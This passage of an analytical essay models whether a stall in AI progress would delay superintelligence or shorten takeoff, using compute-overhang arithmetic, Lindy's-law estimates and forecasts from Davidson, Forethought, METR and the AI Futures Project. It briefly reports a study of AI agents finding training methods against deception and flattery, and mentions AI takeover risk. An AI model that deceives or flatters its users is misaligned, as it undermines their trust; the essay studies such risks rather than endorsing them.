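A crash would also weaken the opponents of regulation. In 2023 OpenAI lobbied successfully to soften the European Union's planned AI rules, according to readers of the essay on short timelines. After a crash, AI companies would have less money for lobbying, and their promises of growth would be less convincing. Some campaigners see a crash as one of their best opportunities. Environmental groups, artists, workers and people who fight disinformation have their own reasons to restrict AI companies, and together they might win limits on computing power, stricter product liability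 and rules on the use of data.

These groups wouldn't need to believe in superintelligence, which makes a coalition easier to form, but the laws it backed might not fit the later danger. Rules on collecting data would hardly affect a method that needed little data, and a cap on computing power wouldn't restrict one that ran on a few chips. Laws aimed at loss of control might be harder to pass than before, because the public would have become more sceptical.

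A stall without a crash would make international agreements easier in one respect, because rivals give up less by accepting limits when none of them is making progress. The employees who signed the July letter wrote that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow AI progress deliberately. Inspectors might need years to develop reliable ways to check what happens in another country's data centres, and much of that work would remain useful whichever paradigm came next.

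A stall would also give defenders more time. Pachocki sees a narrow window in which the best available models can help secure critical computer systems before more dangerous AI arrives, and he considers this need for defences the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. During a stall, attackers' models would stop improving too, so defenders could keep finding and repairing weaknesses without facing much stronger attacks every few months.

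AI systems built before the stall could do some of the safety research themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that reduced ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The agents searched the literature, proposed a method and tested it by training a model for about 30 minutes on one chip. Their best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Suggestions from human researchers did not improve the agents' results.

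Chen and colleagues chose problems that public tests can already measure. People would have to discover how a new paradigm fails before agents could correct its failures in this way. The agents would also need to be trustworthy. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (2025) considered most language models of the time fairly well aligned but was very worried about later ones. A stall at a level where models are useful and still fairly trustworthy would therefore be worth much more than a stall in the 2010s would have been.

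### When more time outweighs a faster finish

Whether a stall helps depends partly on how much safety work people can do in a year of takeoff compared with an earlier year. Call this ratio w. Suppose a stall shortens takeoff by L years and delays superintelligence by D years overall. People then lose L years of takeoff, worth w × L earlier years, and gain D + L earlier years. The exchange is worthwhile if D + L is greater than w × L, or

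D > L × (w − 1)

One reader of the 2023 essay guessed that a pause would add six months at the present level of AI and remove three months at a more advanced level. In that case L and D are both three months, so the pause helps if w is below 2. Another reader put w at about 10 for alignment research, which would make the same pause harmful.

In the two histories imagined earlier, takeoff lasts two years without a stall and three months after one, so L is 1.75 years. Superintelligence arrives on the same date in both, so D is zero and the stall does harm whenever w is above 1. The table shows how long a delay must be to make up for a shorter takeoff. The middle column assumes that safety work done before the new paradigm loses half its value. The last column assumes that all earlier work keeps its value and that takeoff would have lasted only six months without a stall, which makes L three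 months.

| w | Delay needed if takeoff shrinks from 2 years to 3 months | The same, if earlier work loses half its value | Delay needed if takeoff shrinks from 6 months to 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.75 years | 12.5 years | 3 months |
| 5 | 7 years | 23 years | 1 year |
| 10 | 15.75 years | 40.5 years | 2.25 years |

The middle column is the least favourable to a stall because it assumes uninterrupted progress would have stayed with language models. If a new paradigm would have come anyway, safety researchers would have lost the same methods without getting the extra years. The last column matters more as AI takes over AI research. If takeoff would be very fast even without a stall, a stall can't shorten it by much, and even a modest delay makes up for the loss. If progress resumes at the old rate, as Alexander expects, takeoff is no shorter and the whole delay is a gain.

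A stalled year is worth less if safety researchers lose their funding, and more if they have capable AI to help them. The ratio w also differs between kinds of work. It may be very high for experiments on nearly dangerous systems, which can't start until those systems exist. For a treaty that takes five years to negotiate, three months of takeoff are worth almost nothing, and even two years may not be enough. A stall could therefore leave the world with better laws and inspections but less knowledge of the particular system it had to control.

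## Whether a stall brings superintelligence sooner or later

A stall gives the world extra years only if it delays superintelligence compared with uninterrupted progress. It can change the date of superintelligence, the time from the end of the stall to that date, and the speed of takeoff, though not necessarily in the same direction. A jump after a stall shortens the time from the end of the stall to superintelligence. People can mistake this for an earlier date, but the stall usually adds more time than the jump saves.

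### The date after a five-year stall

The earlier example of a five-year technical plateau with flat spending gives a rough estimate of the delay. Effective compute grew by 1.70 orders of magnitude a year before the stall, and an overhang of 3.37 orders built up during it. Nobody knows how much more effective compute superintelligence would need, but suppose it is 12 orders more than the best systems have when the stall begins. Without a stall, growth at the old rate would take 7.1 years to reach that level. If progress stalls for five years, developers then use the whole overhang at once, and growth returns to its old rate, the remaining 8.63 orders take another 5.1 years. Superintelligence would then arrive 10.1 years after the stall began, three years later than without it.

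The delay is the length of the stall minus the progress that the overhang gives back:

delay = stall length − overhang ÷ old yearly growth = 5 − 3.37 ÷ 1.70 = 3.0 years

In this formula, the delay doesn't depend on the distance to superintelligence, as long as the overhang is too small to cover all of that distance. With the earlier example's other assumptions about spending, software and funding, the delay is between 2.7 and 4.5 years.

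The effect on takeoff speed depends on when the stall happens. Suppose takeoff covers the last 3.4 orders of magnitude before superintelligence, which would take two years at the pre-stall rate. If superintelligence is 12 orders of magnitude away, developers use up the overhang long before takeoff begins, and takeoff still lasts two years. If it is five away, the jump carries AI past human-level research ability and most of the way to superintelligence.

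| Years | 12 orders away, steady progress | 12 orders away, five-year stall | 5 orders away, steady progress | 5 orders away, five-year stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until superintelligence | 7.1 | 10.1 | 2.9 | 6.0 |
| From restart to superintelligence | – | 5.1 | – | 1.0 |
| Takeoff | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

So an overhang of this size shortens takeoff only if the stall begins fairly close to human-level research ability. An early stall might produce an equally large jump, but AI would still be too weak afterward to do research by itself.

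### How good the new paradigm would have to be

For a stall to bring superintelligence forward, the new paradigm has to make up for the whole delay. The gain it brings, in addition to the overhang, must satisfy

extra gain > old yearly growth × stall length − overhang = 1.70 × 5 − 3.37 = 5.1 orders of magnitude

The new method would therefore have to be about 130,000 times as efficient as the old one as soon as developers adopted it. Byrnes expects a gain large enough to make this possible. Greenblatt expects early versions of a new method to be inefficient, so they would probably fall far short.

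Faster growth after the restart could have the same effect as a large initial gain. In the case with 12 orders of magnitude to cover, 8.63 would remain after the jump, with 2.1 years left until steady progress would have reached superintelligence. To cover them in that time, effective compute would have to grow by about 4.2 orders of magnitude a year, two and a half times the old rate. Automated research might achieve this, but it could also have sped up progress without a stall.

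If superintelligence is close, the stall delays it, whatever discovery comes at the end. If it is eight orders of magnitude away, for example, steady progress would reach it in 4.7 years, before the five-year stall ended.

For a stall to bring superintelligence sooner, it must also lead researchers to find the new paradigm earlier than they otherwise would have. Suppose the new paradigm brings an extra gain of six orders of magnitude and researchers find it at the end of the five years. With 12 orders to cover, superintelligence then arrives after 6.5 years, about half a year earlier than with the old paradigm alone. But if researchers had found the same method after six years of uninterrupted progress, the old paradigm would already have gained 10.2 orders, and the discovery would have brought superintelligence immediately. The stall would then have delayed superintelligence by half a year.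 In this example, a stall brings the date forward only if it speeds up the discovery by more than a year and a half. The history of AI funding gives little reason to expect a stall to do this reliably.

### How long the search might take

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander estimates the wait for a new paradigm with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will last about as much longer as it has lasted already. The transformer appeared nine years ago. Suppose the present is a random moment in the interval between the transformer and the next advance of similar importance. There is then a 25% chance that at least three-quarters of the interval has already passed, in which case at most three years remain. In general,

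chance of waiting more than t years = 9 ÷ (9 + t)

The median wait is nine years, but there is a 10% chance of waiting more than 81. If AI needs an advance as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the formula uses 16 years instead of nine. The table shows how much the expected wait depends on which past advance is the right comparison.

| Last comparable advance | Years since | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 90% chance within |
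|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 18 years |
| Transformer | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 81 years |
| Modern deep learning | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 144 years |

Alexander concludes that even people who think language models can't reach general human ability should expect a 25% chance that the paradigm needed to reach it will arrive within three to five years. People who think language models can reach it expect that to take roughly the same time.

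The assumption of a random moment is hard to check with so few advances. On Alexander's list, 43 years passed between an early multi-layer network in 1967 and modern deep learning, and then only seven before the transformer. In 1970, the rule would have given a 7% chance that no new paradigm would arrive before 2010. In 2016, it would have given even odds of one within six years, and the transformer appeared the next year. These results neither confirm nor refute the rule.

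One advance as important as the transformer might also not be enough. If superintelligence needed two such advances, one after the other, the chance of getting both within three years would be far below 25%.

Alexander considers Lindy's law an upper bound on the wait. Later ideas may be harder to find, but the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented rate, and AI will soon help them. This argument is weakest if AI research stalls, because researchers would leave in an AI winter, and in a technical plateau AI's usefulness to them would stop growing quickly.

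The estimated wait also lengthens as a stall continues. This rule gives a 36% chance of finding a successor to the transformer in the next five years. If a stall began in 2030 and nobody had found one by then, the chance for the following five years would be 28%. If nobody had found one by 2035 either, the chance for the five years after that would be 22%.

### What a stall causes and what it reveals

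A stall can change a forecast without delaying anything. Suppose a forecaster sees a 60% chance that language models will lead to superintelligence in five years, and a 40% chance that it needs a new paradigm and will take 15. The average of the two is nine years. A technical plateau then begins. The forecaster had thought this had a 10% chance of happening if language models were enough and an 80% chance if they weren't. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a new paradigm is necessary rises from 40% to 84%:

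(0.4 × 0.8) ÷ (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.84

The average forecast, still counted from the original date, rises from nine years to 13.4. But if a new paradigm was necessary all along, superintelligence was 15 years away from that date, and the plateau revealed this without delaying it.

An imposed pause, by contrast, is weak evidence of how hard superintelligence is to build, because governments can stop a method that is working well. Any delay comes from the pause itself. An AI winter can be partly evidence of difficulty and partly a cause of delay, because investors may leave when the technology disappoints them or when interest rates rise.

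The three-year delay calculated above therefore describes a pause or an unnecessary winter better than a technical plateau. In a technical plateau, nobody could have chosen uninterrupted progress with the old method, so it is more useful to compare responses to the plateau, such as spending more or less on the search for a new method.

The same distinction explains two findings that seem to conflict. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, concluded that the easier AGI is to develop, the sooner it arrives and the faster takeoff will be. But for a fixed level of difficulty, AGI arrives later if takeoff is faster. In his model, shortening takeoff by two years delays AGI by three. A slower takeoff brings AGI sooner because AI that can speed up research appears long before AGI and helps people develop it. A plateau that suggests AGI is hard to develop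 is therefore a reason to expect a slower takeoff. But if language models stall before they can help much with research, and the difficulty of developing AGI is unchanged, AGI comes later and takeoff is faster.

### Davidson's model of takeoff

Davidson measures takeoff from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means companies could profitably make the necessary changes within a year. This period ends roughly where takeoff to superintelligence begins under this report's definition, so his figures are not directly comparable with the two years above.

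His full report for Open Philanthropy estimates how long takeoff, the period from 20% to full automation, would last by dividing the extra effective compute needed by its yearly growth. He guesses that full automation needs four orders of magnitude more effective compute than 20% automation, but considers anything from one to eight plausible. Without help from AI, effective compute would grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first and about 0.4 later, when developers could no longer take over a larger share of the world's chips. At an average of 0.5, takeoff would last eight years.

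A fuller simulation, which includes both delays in research and AI's help with it, gives five years. Davidson then varied all the inputs at random, allowing that AI research might be easier to automate than other work. The median fell to about three years, with a 10% chance of less than ten months and a 10% chance of more than 12 years. He also guessed that superintelligence would follow in less than a year, because AI could speed up software research more than tenfold.

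Many of the fastest projected takeoffs result from spare chips. If AGI turns out to be easy to develop, developers will still be using a small share of the world's chips when takeoff begins and can quickly start using more. Davidson's median assumption was that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 10<sup>36</sup> calculations. Assuming 10<sup>31</sup> instead raises the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year from 25% to 40%.

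Spare chips might also offset part of a delay. If nobody has trained AGI by about 2035, Davidson expects there to be enough computing power to run hundreds of millions of copies of the best AI systems. Developers could let each system reason for longer or make many attempts at a problem, and so automate AI research with weaker systems than they would otherwise need. He thinks this could bring AGI forward by about five years. However, developers would get this gain whenever AGI arrives late, whether or not research stalls, and they have already used some of it by building reasoning models.

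The model assumes that developers reach AGI by improving the current paradigm, so it cannot show whether a plateau will end or how efficient a successor paradigm would be. It is more useful for estimating what happens after developers have a method that works and improves with scale.

### Software that improves itself

If AI systems take over AI research, progress could speed up even with a fixed number of chips. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, sets out the condition for this. It depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles once. Once AI does all the research, doubling its efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If r is above one, the extra researchers more than double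 efficiency again, and progress accelerates. If r is below one, improvements get harder to find faster than research effort grows, and progress slows.

Forethought compared past software improvements with growth in the number of researchers and concluded that r was probably above one. For language models, it estimated that efficiency had doubled about every six months. Algorithms in general have a more mixed record. In one analysis covering several decades, nearly half of the types of algorithm hardly improved, while about a quarter became twice as efficient in less than a year. Software for a new paradigm might improve at any of these rates, so the record of language models is a weak guide.

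Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) turns this condition into a forecast. It starts when AI can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast. The simulation keeps computing power constant and uses three main inputs:

- Software progress immediately becomes between two and 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of eight.
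- The value of r lies between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- Software can improve by another six to 16 orders of magnitude before it reaches its limits.

The time each doubling takes, compared with the one before, is

ratio = 2<sup>p × (1 ÷ r − 1)</sup>

Here p accounts for researchers getting in one another's way when they work at the same time. Suppose p is 0.5 and software had been doubling every three months. An eightfold speed-up cuts the first doubling to about 11 days. If r is 1.2, each later doubling takes 6% less time than the last, and if r is 0.8, each takes 9% more. Forethought also assumes that r falls towards zero as software approaches its limits, so even an accelerating process eventually slows down.

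In about 60% of the simulations, AI makes at least three years' worth of overall progress in a year or less, and in about 20% it makes at least ten years' worth. All of this progress comes from software, although software contributed only about half of recent progress. Forethought doubts the exact figures but thinks that 30 years of progress in one year would probably require a major paradigm change, which the model leaves out.

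A five-year stall leaves an overhang of unused resources large enough for about two years of progress at the old rate. Automated research could bring a larger jump even without an overhang. If a new paradigm both automated research and put the overhang to use, most of the jump might come from the automation.

### What extra chips would do to takeoff

Computing power can still affect how quickly automated research proceeds. In 2026, a simulation based on the AI Futures Model estimated how much takeoff would slow if an AI company lost nine-tenths of the computing power it used for experiments, automated researchers and final training runs. The median answer was about six times slower, with an 80% range from 3.5 to eight. The mathematics behind it reduces to

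slowdown = 10<sup>(a + β) ÷ (1 + β)</sup>

where a measures how strongly research effort depends on computing power, and β how quickly better algorithms get harder to find. Values of 0.55 for a and 1 for β, for example, give a slowdown of about six. The company has to do its experiments and train its systems with a tenth of the computing power. It can partly compensate with better software, but it then has to look for improvements that are harder to find.

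The formula also suggests the reverse, that a company with ten times as much computing power at the same level of capability could go through takeoff about six times as fast. A chip overhang might therefore make takeoff much shorter. But a stall would not necessarily give AI more computing power than it would otherwise have had on reaching human-level research ability, because steady progress would also have increased the supply.

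In the example with 12 orders of magnitude to cover, a stall can make takeoff either slower or faster. Human-level research ability lies 8.6 orders above the starting point. With steady progress, training compute supplies about 3.5 of those orders and software supplies the rest. After a stall with flat spending, training compute supplies only 3.0, because researchers kept improving software during the five-year stall. Takeoff then begins with about a third as much computing power as in the steady case and takes about 2.5 times as long. But if the new paradigm can't use any of the software developed during the stall, developers have to make up the difference after the restart, partly with more chips. Training compute then supplies 4.0 orders, and takeoff is about 2.5 times as fast as in the steady case.

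The formula describes current language models with a fixed amount of computing power, so this is a rough use of it. It still suggests that takeoff after a stall is faster if the supply of chips has grown more than usable knowledge has. A new paradigm efficient enough to need few chips at first would also leave many spare for takeoff.

### Whether late means slow or sudden

Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* compares full automation of AI research by 2027, 2035 and 2045, and predicts a slower takeoff the later automation comes. One of its 2035 scenarios includes a brief AI winter after the current paradigm reaches its limits, but it still predicts slower progress after automation than if automation came by 2027.

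Forethought gives two reasons to expect a later takeoff to be slower. First, AI could speed up its own development by improving software, designing better chips or building more chip factories. Developers will probably automate the fastest of these first, so if no rapid takeoff has occurred by 2045, a later one is more likely to depend on chip production, which is much slower than writing software. Second, if every improvement in AI is difficult and expensive, human-level AI will arrive late and further improvements will remain slow. Cotra also suggests in the AI newsletter Planned Obsolescence that a slower takeoff probably goes with longer timelines.

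Shulman and Sandberg reached the opposite conclusion because they assumed that a missing insight causes the delay and that little work remains once researchers find it. In Forethought's account, AI is late because each step is hard, so finding one missing idea would not make the other steps easy.

Kokotajlo raised the same disagreement when he and his colleagues published the AI Futures Model in December 2025. In the model, early dates tend to go with fast takeoffs, partly because some of the same inputs speed up progress both before and after coding is automated. He wasn't sure this was right, and part of him thought a late takeoff should be extremely fast, because vast amounts of computing power would have accumulated and the first methods to succeed would use it inefficiently, leaving much to improve.

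The cause of a stall gives some indication of which view fits, but its length alone does not. If AI slows because each further gain needs a larger data centre, and speeds up again only as companies build more of them, Forethought's reasoning is stronger. If spending and chip production continue but capabilities barely improve until somebody finds a different method, the situation is closer to the one Shulman and Sandberg describe. Even then, the method may need years of further work, as Greenblatt expects.

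A later date also has advantages and disadvantages that don't depend on takeoff speed, so a delay isn't always beneficial even if takeoff is gradual. Two contributors to Forethought's note made rough estimates of how good the future would be if people avoided an AI takeover. They rated the future 29% and 54% better if AI research was automated by 2035 than if it was automated by 2027, mainly because extreme concentration of power seemed less likely. They also rated 2035 as 93% and 58% better than 2045, mainly because authoritarian governments might gain more influence over a later transition. A later date would also leave more time for a war or an engineered pandemic to do lasting damage. The contributors warned that slightly different assumptions could reverse their ranking of the dates.

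### Forecasts after METR's report

A stall can delay superintelligence by years only if it begins in time. Forecasts of how much time remains depend heavily on the model. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticised the AI Futures Model because changing just one of its 33 parameters, which measures whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier, could move the date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. METR's own model used eight parameters and deliberately cautious assumptions. It predicted that over 99% of AI research would be automated in late 2032 if computing power and algorithms kept improving at the rates of early 2026.

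Other forecasters were already moving towards earlier dates. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo brought his median for full coding automation forward from late 2029 to mid-2028.

METR's findings at Anthropic in the autumn led to a much larger change. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's help had sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November 2026. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. They define this as AI so good at research that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts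 at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

This forecast draws on several methods. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement in a straight line gives a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of their model in which AI sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026, the median was February 2027. The median was later when the runs also had to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, because this implied slower growth than was typical of the first set. The shift in the median is a reason not to rely on the exact month, especially as the model had failed to predict the acceleration.

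In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, possibly as early as 2027. Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

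The same evidence can change forecasts of when AI will automate AI research and how fast progress will then be by different amounts. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, became much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating on fixed computing power. Better models had increased research labour faster than he expected. The doubling of progress at Anthropic also ruled out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent any large speed-up, but it did not rule out a shortage later. Algorithms that work only in larger training runs could also hold progress back.

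If these forecasts are roughly right, a stall now would begin when AI is close to human-level research ability, which is when an overhang shortens takeoff most. A five-year imposed pause could still delay superintelligence by several years. A technical plateau in 2027 or 2028 would mean that the acceleration had met an obstacle that automated researchers couldn't overcome. If the obstacle were a lack of computing power, progress would probably resume as fast as companies could build data centres. If it were a missing idea, chips could accumulate while many automated researchers searched for it, and those researchers could start improving the new method as soon as they found it.
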